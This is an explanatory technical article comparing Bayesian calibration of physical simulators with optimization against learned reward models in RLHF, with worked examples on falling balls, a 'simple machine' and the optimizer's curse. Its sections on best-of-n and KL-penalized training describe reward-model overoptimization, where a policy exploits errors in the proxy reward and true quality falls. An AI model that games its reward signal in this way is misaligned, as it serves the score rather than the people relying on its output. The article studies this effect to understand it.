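# Optimizing against a learned reward model versus predicting with a calibrated simulator

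## What are a calibrated simulator and a learned reward model, and how is each used?

A calibrated simulator is a computer model of a real system, such as the climate or a welding process, with its unknown parameters set by comparing its output with observations. A learned reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's responses, trained on people's judgements of which responses are better. Both are imperfect models fitted to limited data, but people mostly use them differently. A scientist runs a calibrated simulator to predict what will happen under conditions of interest. A developer uses the reward model's score as a target, either searching for responses that score as high as possible or training a system to produce them. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model is wrong, and searching for high scores finds both kinds.

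### The calibrated simulator

Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, define calibration as estimating a simulator's unknown parameters from observational data. They list applications in climate science, cardiology, drug therapy and hydrology. Such a simulator takes as input the conditions of an experiment, which the experimenter can usually set or record, and parameters that nobody can measure directly or precisely enough.

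The usual practice had been to adjust the parameters by ad hoc fitting and then to predict with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, replaced this with a statistical framework that allows for remaining uncertainty about the parameters and for faults in the simulator itself. In the notation of a later lecture, O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, the central equation is

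$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i .$$

An observation equals the simulator's output at the fitted parameters, plus discrepancy, plus noise. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* has an example simple enough to show what each term does. Derek Bingham and Jason Loeppky dropped wiffle balls (light plastic balls with holes in them) from 21 heights, three times from each, and timed the 63 falls. Here $z_i$ is the measured time of drop $i$ and $x_i$ is its height. The simulator $\eta$ is the school formula $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$, which gives the time $t$ to fall a distance $h$ under gravitational acceleration $g$. The parameter $\theta$ is $g$, which the example treats as unknown. The formula ignores air resistance, so it misses the real time by an amount that depends on the height even at the best value of $g$, and that amount is the discrepancy $\delta(x_i)$. The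 noise $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error, the reason why three drops from one height give three slightly different times. (Kennedy and O'Hagan's original equation also multiplies the simulator by a scale factor. As *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) points out, one can regard that factor as one more parameter.)

The analyst has to estimate $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, although the data show only their combined effect. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave $\delta$ a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves that encodes how smooth and variable the analyst expects the discrepancy to be. The textbook chapter uses a simplified version of their method. For each candidate value of $g$, it subtracts the simulated times from the measured ones and fits a Gaussian process to the differences. It then chooses the $g$ for which the differences are most probable.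 This gives 7.387 metres per second squared, about a quarter below the true 9.81.

The low figure partly compensates for the missing air resistance, since weaker gravity also makes a ball fall more slowly. For a drop of 2.25 metres, the formula gives 0.68 seconds with true gravity and 0.78 seconds with the fitted value. The estimated discrepancy is mostly negative, so it removes some of the extra time. It is largest at middle heights and close to zero at the lowest and highest. The gravity value and the discrepancy may both be wrong even if adding the discrepancy to the formula's result predicts the fall well. O'Hagan notes that for any value of $\theta$, some discrepancy function makes this sum match reality exactly. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that leaving $\delta$ out forces the parameters to absorb the whole mismatch, which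 often biases them. Wilkinson and Lanyon suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a discrepancy term can correct a simulator's predictions, but that correcting inferences about its parameters is much harder.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) describe better prediction as the usual main goal of calibration, though the parameter values are sometimes of scientific interest in themselves. In the ball example, the chapter's aim is to predict fall times for heights between 2 and 2.5 metres, a gap with measurements on both sides but none inside it. Predicting fall times from heights far above the highest drop would require extrapolation, and the data carry no direct information about the discrepancy there.

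### The learned reward model

Reward models come from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its standard form in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. The result is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and later steps start from this base policy. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, which is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In an example from PRISM, a dataset of such comparisons, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change.

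To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(q, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $q$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,y_1)}}{e^{r(q,y_1)} + e^{r(q,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(q,y_1) - r(q,y_2))}} .$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each recorded choice. The loss for a pair is the negative of this logarithm. It is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so confident mistakes have the most effect on how the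 scores are adjusted. The formula also treats everyone who compares responses as having the same preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that the estimated rewards can be biased when preferences differ.

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, called the proxy reward. The new layer computes this number as a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network computes from the prompt and response (4,096 features in LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model). The true reward is the quality that developers want the proxy reward to represent, and nobody observes it during optimization.

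### Best-of-n and KL-penalized training

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which draws $n$ responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This procedure leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but it defines a new policy because it produces high-scoring responses more often than the base policy does.

Researchers measure how far such a policy has moved from the base policy $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

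$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid q) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid q)}{\pi_0(y \mid q)} .$$

The KL divergence from the base policy is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the new policy never produces the responses that held half of the base policy's probability, and doubles the probability of every other response, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

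For best-of-n the value follows from a short calculation. Replace each response's score by its rank $u$ among the base policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no two responses tie, $u$ is uniformly distributed under the base policy, and the highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. That density is also the probability ratio between the two policies, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} .$$

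The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so a good one and a bad one move the policy equally far for the same $n$. The distance is 0.19 nats for $n = 2$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 5.91 for $n = 1{,}000$. The largest run in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used $n = 60{,}000$, which gives about 10 nats. Each further 2.3 nats requires roughly ten times as many samples.

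Language models can produce the same response twice, so the assumption of no ties doesn't hold exactly for them. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound on the actual divergence. For example, if the base policy always gives the same answer, best-of-n gives it too, so the true divergence is zero for every $n$.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. Developers sample responses, score them with the reward model and adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. To keep the policy from drifting too far, they commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. Averaged over prompts, the training then maximizes

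$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(q,y)\,] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies the base probability of each response by $e^{r(q,y)/\tau}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that the base policy produces equally often and whose scores differ by 2. With $\tau = 1$ the better-scoring one becomes about 7 times as frequent as the other, and with $\tau = 0.5$ about 55 times.

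*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in an idealized limit, best-of-n and this kind of constrained optimum reach the same policy at a matched KL budget. In practice, though, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n. With both methods, they saw response quality first rise and then fall as optimization continued, which they call overoptimization. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses, KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the base, and a policy that has moved farther need not have larger errors.

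### One notation for both models

Write $f(x)$ for the true quantity at an input $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ for the fitted model's value there. Then

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the model's error, and the inputs in the fitting data come from some distribution $P$.

For the falling ball, $x$ is a height and $P$ is the distribution of heights from which Bingham and Loeppky dropped their balls. The error $e(x)$ is simulated time minus real time, which is the discrepancy with its sign reversed, $-\delta(x)$. If the analyst adds an estimate of the discrepancy to the simulator's output, $e(x)$ is the remaining error. For the reward model, $x$ is a prompt paired with a response, $P$ is the distribution of pairs that people judged, and $e(x)$ is proxy reward minus true reward.

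In prediction, someone picks $x$ for reasons that have nothing to do with $e(x)$. A person wants the fall time from 2.25 metres because a certain ledge is that high, and the model's error at that height, whatever it is, had no part in the choice. In optimization the input is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \hat f(x) = \arg\max_x\,[\,f(x) + e(x)\,],$$

and the error now sits inside the rule that picks the input. A response can win because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Under best-of-n every candidate is still an ordinary draw from the base policy, and only the selection among the draws depends on the error. Reinforcement learning can go further, and make common a response that the base policy would almost never have produced.

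Fitting either model is an optimization over its parameters, with the data held fixed. The two uses differ because optimizing against the reward model also requires a search over inputs, with the fitted model held fixed, while predicting with the simulator does not.

### Limits of the comparison

A simulator has physical laws built in. Whatever the value of $g$, the formula for the ball gives zero time for zero height, and four times the height takes twice as long. *Calibration and Sensitivity* also fits a Gaussian process to the 63 drops without the formula. The resulting curve wiggles where fall time should simply rise with height, and its uncertainty between 2 and 2.5 metres is larger than the chapter's author would expect. In *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction*, Higdon, Kennedy and colleagues say that the structure in the simulator code makes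 useful inference possible from very few observations. A reward network has no comparable law of quality built in. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The two kinds of model may therefore differ in the size and shape of their errors as well as in how people use them, so a reward model that fails where a simulator succeeds does not by itself show that optimization was the cause.

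The notation also fits the reward model less exactly. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. You can check a simulated fall time in seconds with a stopwatch, but a reward of 3 has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model so that the base policy's average score is 0. The constant doesn't affect optimization within a prompt, because best-of-n keeps the same response and the constant cancels in the KL-penalized solution when the probabilities are rescaled. The error matters to this optimization only if it varies among responses to the same prompt.

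Each model has more than one use. *Calibration and Sensitivity* lists optimizing some aspect of the real process as one possible aim of calibration. An engineer who searches a welding simulator for the current that gives the strongest weld is maximizing $\hat f(x)$, just as a developer does with a reward model. Developers also use reward models to rank finished responses and to filter data. Filtering is a mild form of selection. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of a model's responses moves the distribution by $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11 nats, compared with 5.91 nats for keeping the best of 1,000.

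### Two meanings of "calibration"

A simulator is calibrated, in Kennedy and O'Hagan's sense, when its parameters have been adjusted to fit observations. In forecasting and machine learning, "calibrated" usually means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A reward model is calibrated in this second sense if, among all comparisons where it gives one response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, people prefer that response 73 per cent of the time. Score calibration, the corresponding property for rewards, means that responses scored $s$ have an average true reward of $s$.

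A model can have one property without the other. The ball simulator with $g = 7.387$ is calibrated to its data, but without the discrepancy correction it predicts times that are too long at middle heights. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges. They called its score the gold reward and always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, however narrow the margin. The reward models they trained on these labels were miscalibrated, so they rescaled the models' outputs against labels that did reflect the margin. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the responses, so best-of-n picks the same response before and after.

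## How well does a calibrated simulator predict away from its data?

A simulator with the wrong structure can still predict well near its data. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) lists reasons why a simulator differs from reality, including wrong parameter values, incomplete science, coding bugs and errors in solving the equations. Calibration changes only the parameter values, but it can hide the other faults, as the low gravity value hid the missing air resistance in the falling-ball example. Away from the data, the errors from the wrong parameter values and from the other faults may no longer cancel.

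Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan studied the effect with an invented "simple machine" that turns effort $x$ into work. They chose the true curve themselves, so anyone can compute the simulator's error at any input. The real machine and its simulator are

$$f(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + x/20}, \qquad \eta(x, \theta) = \theta x .$$

The parameter $\theta$ is the machine's efficiency, the work it does per unit of effort. Its true value, 0.65, is the slope of the real curve at zero effort. As effort rises, friction takes a growing share of the work. At an effort of 4, the machine would do 2.60 units of work without friction, but it actually does 2.17. The simulator is a straight line, so no value of $\theta$ makes it match the curve.

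### The best-fitting parameter depends on where the data lie

A common definition of the best-fitting parameter is the L2 definition, which Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, attribute to Tuo and Wu. It picks the value that minimizes the squared error over the region $\Omega$ that the data cover:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \int_\Omega \left[f(x) - \eta(x,\theta)\right]^2 dx .$$

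Ordinary least squares approaches $\theta^*$ as observations accumulate, provided that they cover $\Omega$ evenly. If they cluster, the integral gains the density of the data as a weight. For the simple machine, setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives

$$\theta^* = \frac{\int_\Omega x f(x)\, dx}{\int_\Omega x^2\, dx} = \frac{\int_\Omega x^2 \cdot \frac{f(x)}{x}\, dx}{\int_\Omega x^2\, dx} .$$

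The machine's actual efficiency at effort $x$ is $f(x)/x$, which is 0.59 at an effort of 2, 0.54 at 4 and 0.50 at 6. The best fit is an average of these efficiencies with weights proportional to $x^2$, so data from higher efforts give a lower value. O'Hagan gives its limit with unlimited data as 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 for 0.1 to 4, and 0.529 for 2 to 6.

None of these estimates equals the true efficiency, 0.65, and more data only make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. With 91 observations between 2 and 6 and no discrepancy term, O'Hagan's estimate is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, which puts it 17 standard deviations below the true efficiency.

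Each fit still works within the range of its data. The line fitted to efforts up to 4 is off by less than 0.1 across that range, but at an effort of 6 it predicts 3.40 units of work when the machine delivers 3.00. The line fitted to efforts between 2 and 6 is closer at 6, predicting 3.17, but at an effort of 1 it predicts 0.53 when the real output is 0.62.

In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives its temperature at time $t$ as $\theta_1 t e^{-\theta_2 t}$, but the real curve is $10t(1 + t^2/10)^{-1.5}$, which peaks at 12.17 at time 2.24. When calibrated on 91 observations between times 0.1 and 1, while the object is still warming, the simulator predicts a peak of 19.42 at time 5.00. With observations between 0.4 and 4, which cover the peak, it predicts 11.85 at time 2.52. The wider data improve the predicted peak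 but worsen the estimate of the initial heating rate $\theta_1$, which rises from 10.57 to 12.77 when the true value is 10.

### What a discrepancy term does far from the data

In its usual form, Kennedy and O'Hagan's Gaussian process prior for the discrepancy has mean zero and a covariance that depends only on the distance between two inputs, for instance

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\rho^2}\right).$$

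Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the discrepancy, and $\rho$ is the distance over which its values stay similar. Statisticians call such a prior stationary because its assumptions are the same everywhere on the $x$ axis.

Fix $\theta$ and let $d$ be the vector of differences between the observations and the simulator's output. Let $K$ hold the covariances among the data inputs, $k_x$ the covariances between a new input $x$ and each data input, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the noise variance. The posterior mean and variance of the discrepancy at $x$ are

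$$m(x) = k_x^{\top}(K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} d, \qquad v(x) = \sigma^2 - k_x^{\top}(K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} k_x .$$

Near the data, the entries of $k_x$ are large, so the mean $m(x)$ follows the observed differences and the variance $v(x)$ is small. As $x$ moves away from the data, every entry of $k_x$ goes to zero, and $m(x)$ and $v(x)$ return to the prior mean of zero and the prior variance $\sigma^2$.

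A single noise-free observation shows how fast this happens. If the discrepancy there is $d_1$, then at a distance $r$ the formulas reduce to

$$m = d_1 e^{-r^2/\rho^2}, \qquad v = \sigma^2\left(1 - e^{-2r^2/\rho^2}\right).$$

At a distance $\rho$, 37 per cent of the correction remains and the variance is back to 86 per cent of its prior value. At $2\rho$, the correction is down to 2 per cent and the data have almost no effect on the variance. Many observations together can extend the correction somewhat further, but it still fades, and the prediction becomes the uncorrected simulator's output with an error band of fixed width.

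A band of fixed width can't represent an error that keeps growing. At the true efficiency, the simple machine's discrepancy is

$$f(x) - 0.65x = -\frac{0.65\,x^2}{20 + x},$$

which is $-0.43$ at an effort of 4, $-0.90$ at 6, $-6.5$ at 20 and $-17.3$ at 40. Suppose an analyst sets $\sigma = 0.3$, a reasonable size for the range up to 4. The prior then gives about 95 per cent probability to a discrepancy between $-0.6$ and 0.6 at every effort, including 20, where the real one is ten times larger. Raising $\sigma$ only moves the failure further out. The full prediction interval does widen with $x$ if $\theta$ remains uncertain, because an error in the slope matters more at higher efforts. That widening allows for lines of different slopes, and every one of them is still straight.

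A different prior can let the discrepancy grow. Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, a chapter of an online physics textbook, considers a simulated ball that falls for one second against strong air resistance. By the end, the ball moves at about 4.8 metres per second, while the drag-free formula gives 9.8. Because drag increases with speed, the textbook chooses, before using any data, a covariance that allows a smaller discrepancy at early times. With measurements of height, velocity and acceleration, the prior that encodes this knowledge most strongly gives an estimate of gravity close to the true value. Without a discrepancy term, the estimate is far off, and its uncertainty shrinks with each added kind of measurement.

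### The simple machine under three analyses

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan tried both a vague and an informed discrepancy term on the simple machine, with all observations at efforts up to 4. The vague term is a zero-mean Gaussian process. In Li and Xiong's 2022 comparison, the average efficiency estimate with this term is 0.535 from 31 observations and 0.533 from 61, which is further from the true value of 0.65 than the estimate with no discrepancy term. O'Hagan notes that the posterior distribution is much broader than it is without the term and still misses the true value.

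The estimate goes wrong because the data can't separate $\theta$ from the discrepancy. For an efficiency of 0.65, the discrepancy that reproduces the real curve falls steadily to $-0.43$ at an effort of 4. For 0.533, it is a low hump that never rises above about 0.12. Adding each discrepancy to the simulator's output at that efficiency gives exactly the same curve, so no number of observations can favour one over the other. The choice between them depends on the prior, and the low hump is more plausible under a zero-mean prior.

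Interpolation needs only the sum. At an effort of 1.5, O'Hagan finds that the prediction with the vague term is good and improves with more data. At an effort of 6, more data don't help, because all the data come from efforts of 4 or less. He describes the prediction at 6 as acceptable but says predictions get worse at higher efforts.

The informed analysis adds four conditions on the discrepancy. It is zero at zero effort, its slope there is also zero, and its slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These conditions mean that friction causes no loss at first, then a growing loss as effort increases. The average estimates rise to 0.641 and 0.638, close to the true value.

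The table gives the simulator's uncorrected predictions at each estimate, because only these remain once the Gaussian process has faded. The row without a discrepancy term uses the value the estimate approaches as the number of observations grows, and the other two rows use estimates from 61 observations.

| Discrepancy term | Efficiency | Work at effort 1.5 | Work at effort 6 | Work at effort 20 |
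|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 11.3 |
| Vague | 0.533 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 10.7 |
| Informed | 0.638 | 0.96 | 3.83 | 12.8 |
| Real machine | 0.65 | 0.91 | 3.00 | 6.5 |

At an effort of 1.5 the correction makes up the difference in both analyses that include one. At 6 it may still have some effect, and at 20 it will have gone unless $\rho$ is very large. There the best estimate of the efficiency gives the worst prediction. The reason is visible if the error of the uncorrected simulator is written as two terms:

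$$\hat\theta x - f(x) = (\hat\theta - 0.65)\,x + \frac{0.65\,x^2}{20+x} .$$

The first term comes from the wrong parameter and the second from the wrong structure. At an effort of 6, the terms are $-0.70$ and $0.90$ in the vague analysis, so they largely cancel. In the informed analysis they are $-0.07$ and $0.90$, so most of the structural error remains. A correct parameter therefore improves extrapolation only if the structural error is small there or the analyst knows its shape. The four conditions describe the discrepancy at efforts up to 1.5 but not beyond 4. O'Hagan calls the knowledge required for extrapolation "seriously challenging" to obtain. He also chose his two test inputs in advance, unlike an operator who picks the effort with the highest predicted profit.

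### Separating the wrong parameter from the wrong structure

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, are more optimistic. They argue that recovering the physical parameter is what makes extrapolation reliable, and they extend the method of the 2022 paper to do so. (Shifeng Xiong wrote both papers, each with a different Li.) For one parameter with true value $\theta^p$, they write the discrepancy at any other value $\theta$ as

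$$f(x) - \eta(x,\theta) = \alpha(x) + \beta(x)(\theta - \theta^p) + (\theta-\theta^p)^2\,\omega(x,\theta) .$$

The intrinsic discrepancy $\alpha(x)$ is the error that remains when the parameter is right. The second term, the parametric discrepancy, is the first-order effect of a wrong parameter. The last term is new in the 2026 paper and accounts for curvature in $\theta$. Each of the three functions is unknown and has a Gaussian process prior.

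This split doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself, because $\alpha$ could still absorb a wrong $\theta^p$. The method therefore requires the analyst to state the average of $\alpha$ in advance:

$$\int_\Omega \alpha(x)\,dx = c, \qquad \text{with } c = 0 \text{ by default.}$$

When $\theta = \theta^p$, the last two terms of the decomposition vanish, leaving $\alpha(x) = f(x) - \eta(x,\theta^p)$. An analyst who uses the default therefore assumes that the simulator's errors at its true parameter average to zero over the data range. With several parameters, the analyst has to state one such average for each, over different parts of the range.

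The default, $c = 0$, is false for the simple machine because friction only reduces the output. In the 2022 paper, applying it over efforts from 0.2 to 4 gives an efficiency of 0.574, hardly better than the L2 value. Assuming a zero average only over efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction matters little, gives 0.628, and supplying the correct average over the full range gives exactly 0.65. In a falling-ball example with a true gravity of 10, the L2 value is 7.41, the default gives 7.76, and a zero average over the first half of the fall gives 8.94. The improvement comes from what the analyst knew about friction and drag. Li and Xiong note that different constraints define different values of $\theta^p$, and they show that treating $c$ as unknown makes the parameter unidentifiable again.

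The 2026 paper's test of extrapolation uses this system and simulator:

$$f(x) = 2.5x + \sin(2\pi x), \qquad \eta(x,\theta) = \theta x + \cos(\pi x)\left[(\theta - 2.5)^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right].$$

Li and Xiong fit both their method and L2 calibration to noisy observations on $[0,1]$ and predict on $[-1,2]$, repeating the experiment 50 times. With 61 observations, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the parameter is 0.01 for their method, 0.54 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's and 0.80 for L2 calibration. They plot the predictions but don't tabulate them. In the plots, their method and L2 calibration both fit well on $[0,1]$, and theirs stays closer to the true curve outside that range. A calculation at $x = 2$, where the true value is 5.00, gives an idea of the difference. The simulator alone gives 4.67 with the true parameter and 3.71 with the L2 parameter value of about 1.70.

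Several features of this test favour the new method. At the true parameter the discrepancy is $\sin(2\pi x) + \tfrac{1}{3}\cos(\pi x)$, which averages exactly zero over $[0,1]$, so the default constraint is true. The discrepancy also oscillates without growing, and its size never exceeds 1.34. An error in $\theta$ causes a prediction error that grows with distance from the data, so in this system the parameter matters most far from the data. In the simple machine the structural error grows too, so the right parameter does not prevent large prediction errors there. The true value, 2.5, is also the midpoint of the uniform prior on $[1.5, 3.5]$. Every simulation in the paper places the truth at the midpoint of its prior range, so a method that ignored the data and returned the prior mean would have estimated the parameter without error.

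Li and Xiong also report that their estimates barely change when the constraint is wrong. In one example, the true parameter is 2 and the correct value of $c$ is $-11/30$. Substituting the default $c = 0$ into the paper's own equations gives a parameter of 1.82, yet the estimates stay within about 0.01 of 2. Neither the constraint nor the field data can explain this, because the data can't determine the parameter without $c$. The prior or the simulator may be responsible, since 2 is again the midpoint of the prior and also the point about which the simulator's curvature in $\theta$ is centred. Simulations with the true value elsewhere in the prior range would show whether the estimates are still insensitive to a wrong constraint.

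### The lithography mirrors

Li and Xiong's industrial application is a harder test because nobody designed the real system to suit the method. The mirrors in machines that print the most advanced computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light consist of many thin layers, which diffuse into one another when heated. The data are 100 reflectance measurements taken after heating at temperatures between 250 and 500 for various times. The simulator describes diffusion with two unknown parameters, how strongly a barrier layer blocks it and how sensitive it is to temperature. It omits local roughness, uneven deposition and abrupt structural changes.

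The researchers fitted five methods to the measurements at temperatures up to 400 and predicted the rest. One competing method, the orthogonal Gaussian process, restricts the discrepancy so that it can't imitate small changes in the parameters. Another, Bayesian projected calibration, targets the L2 value.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Observations inside the 90% interval |
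|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.0303 | 0.0244 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.0232 | 0.0197 | 60% |
| Bayesian projected calibration | 0.1132 | 0.1075 | 0% |
| Decomposition without the curvature term | 0.0276 | 0.0222 | 100% |
| Decomposition with the curvature term | 0.0109 | 0.0095 | 100% |

At mid-range parameter values, the simulator's reflectance falls from about 0.64 under the mildest conditions to 0.45 under the harshest. An error of 0.011 is small against that range, and the full method has less than half the error of its nearest competitor. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gave nearly flat posteriors for both parameters. It predicted less accurately than the full method, but its wide intervals covered almost every observation. The orthogonal and projected methods gave narrow posteriors, but their intervals missed 40 and 100 per cent of the observations respectively,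 so a narrow posterior did not indicate good extrapolation.

The result is evidence that the method can extrapolate, within limits. It comes from one split of one dataset, and the researchers modified the data before publication because the company that supplied it required confidentiality. They also take the accurate predictions as evidence that the method found the true values of the physical parameters, which nobody can observe. The simple machine is a counterexample. At an effort of 6, the uncorrected simulator predicts better with an efficiency of 0.533 than with 0.638, because its two errors cancel.

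### Which assumptions data can check

The better extrapolation depends on assuming that the intrinsic discrepancy has the stated average and that it stays small, or follows a known shape, beyond the data.

More observations of the same kind can't test the first, since every value of $c$ comes with a parameter that fits equally well, but a separate measurement of the parameter could. For example, a pendulum can be used to measure gravity, and very precise observations at tiny efforts would reveal the simple machine's initial slope. Observations of similar systems can also help. In a toy example in *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022), sharing information about parameters and discrepancies between individuals reduced posterior uncertainty by 70 per cent on average. Sharing helps only to the extent that the individuals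 resemble one another, and adding more individuals doesn't widen the range of inputs if all their data come from the same range.

Testing the second assumption requires observations from outside the range. The mirror study included them, and its test supports the method up to a temperature of 500. The test doesn't cover 600, where a new kind of damage might set in.

Data inside the range can show that the model's structure is wrong. An analyst who fits the simple machine separately to low and high efforts would see the fitted efficiency fall from 0.605 to 0.529, although O'Hagan points out that detecting any curvature takes a lot of data even in this example. The analyst would still not know how the real curve continues beyond the range. For example, the parabola $0.65x - 0.0271x^2$ has the correct initial slope, bends downwards, and stays within about 0.011 of the real curve between efforts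 of 0 and 4. That difference is roughly the noise in a single observation in Li and Xiong's 2022 simulations. At an effort of 24, however, the parabola predicts almost no work, while the real machine delivers 7.1 units.

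## Why does maximizing a model expose errors that prediction hides?

To find the simple machine's most profitable effort, an operator computes the predicted profit at every effort the machine allows and picks the effort with the highest prediction. Her choice depends on the fitted model's errors, whereas O'Hagan's choice of efforts for testing his predictions did not.

Maximizing a learned model can go wrong in two ways. It favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, even if every option closely resembles the fitting data. It can also lead to inputs that are rare or absent in those data, where the model's errors may be much larger. The two effects often occur together, but either can occur alone.

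### Selection among noisy estimates

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The reason takes only a few lines. Let option $i$ have true value $v_i$ and estimate $s_i = v_i + e_i$, where each error $e_i$ averages zero. Call the option with the highest estimate $w$ and the option with the highest true value $b$. Then $s_w \ge s_b$ and $v_w \le v_b$, so

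$$e_w = s_w - v_w \;\ge\; s_b - v_b = e_b .$$

Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the model's errors, so the error on that option, $e_b$, averages zero. The error on the option the model scores highest is at least $e_b$, and it is larger whenever noise makes another option win, so its average is above zero. This argument also applies to options close to the data.

Suppose 100 responses have true rewards drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the reward model adds an independent standard normal error to each. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt 2 = 3.55$. Because true reward and error have the same distribution, each makes up half of that score on average, or about 1.77. Over all 100 responses the error still averages zero, and the score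 of a response chosen in advance, such as number 37, is an unbiased estimate of its true reward.

An overestimated winner may still be a good choice. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish the overstatement of the chosen option's value from the regret, which is how far its true value falls short of the best one available. Here the best of the 100 responses has a true reward of 2.51 on average, so the average regret is 0.73, less than half the overstatement. If three options are equally good, the regret is zero whichever is chosen, but the winner's estimate is still too high by 0.85 on average when the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.

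The overstatement shrinks as the true values spread apart, because noise then changes the choice less often. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing equalled the standard deviation of the noise, the average overstatement was 0.54. At three times that spacing, it was 0.07, and the best option was chosen 98 per cent of the time. These overstatements come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixes a programming error that made the original figures too low.

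For normally distributed values and errors with standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$, the averages for the winner among $n$ candidates are

$$\text{score} = \kappa_n\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{true value} = \kappa_n\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws. The table sets $\sigma_v = 1$.

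| Candidates | Standard deviation of error | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

A longer search widens the gap between the chosen candidate's predicted and actual value, but it also finds better candidates. Under these assumptions, the optimizer's curse makes results worse than predicted but doesn't make further search harmful. This may not hold for other error distributions.

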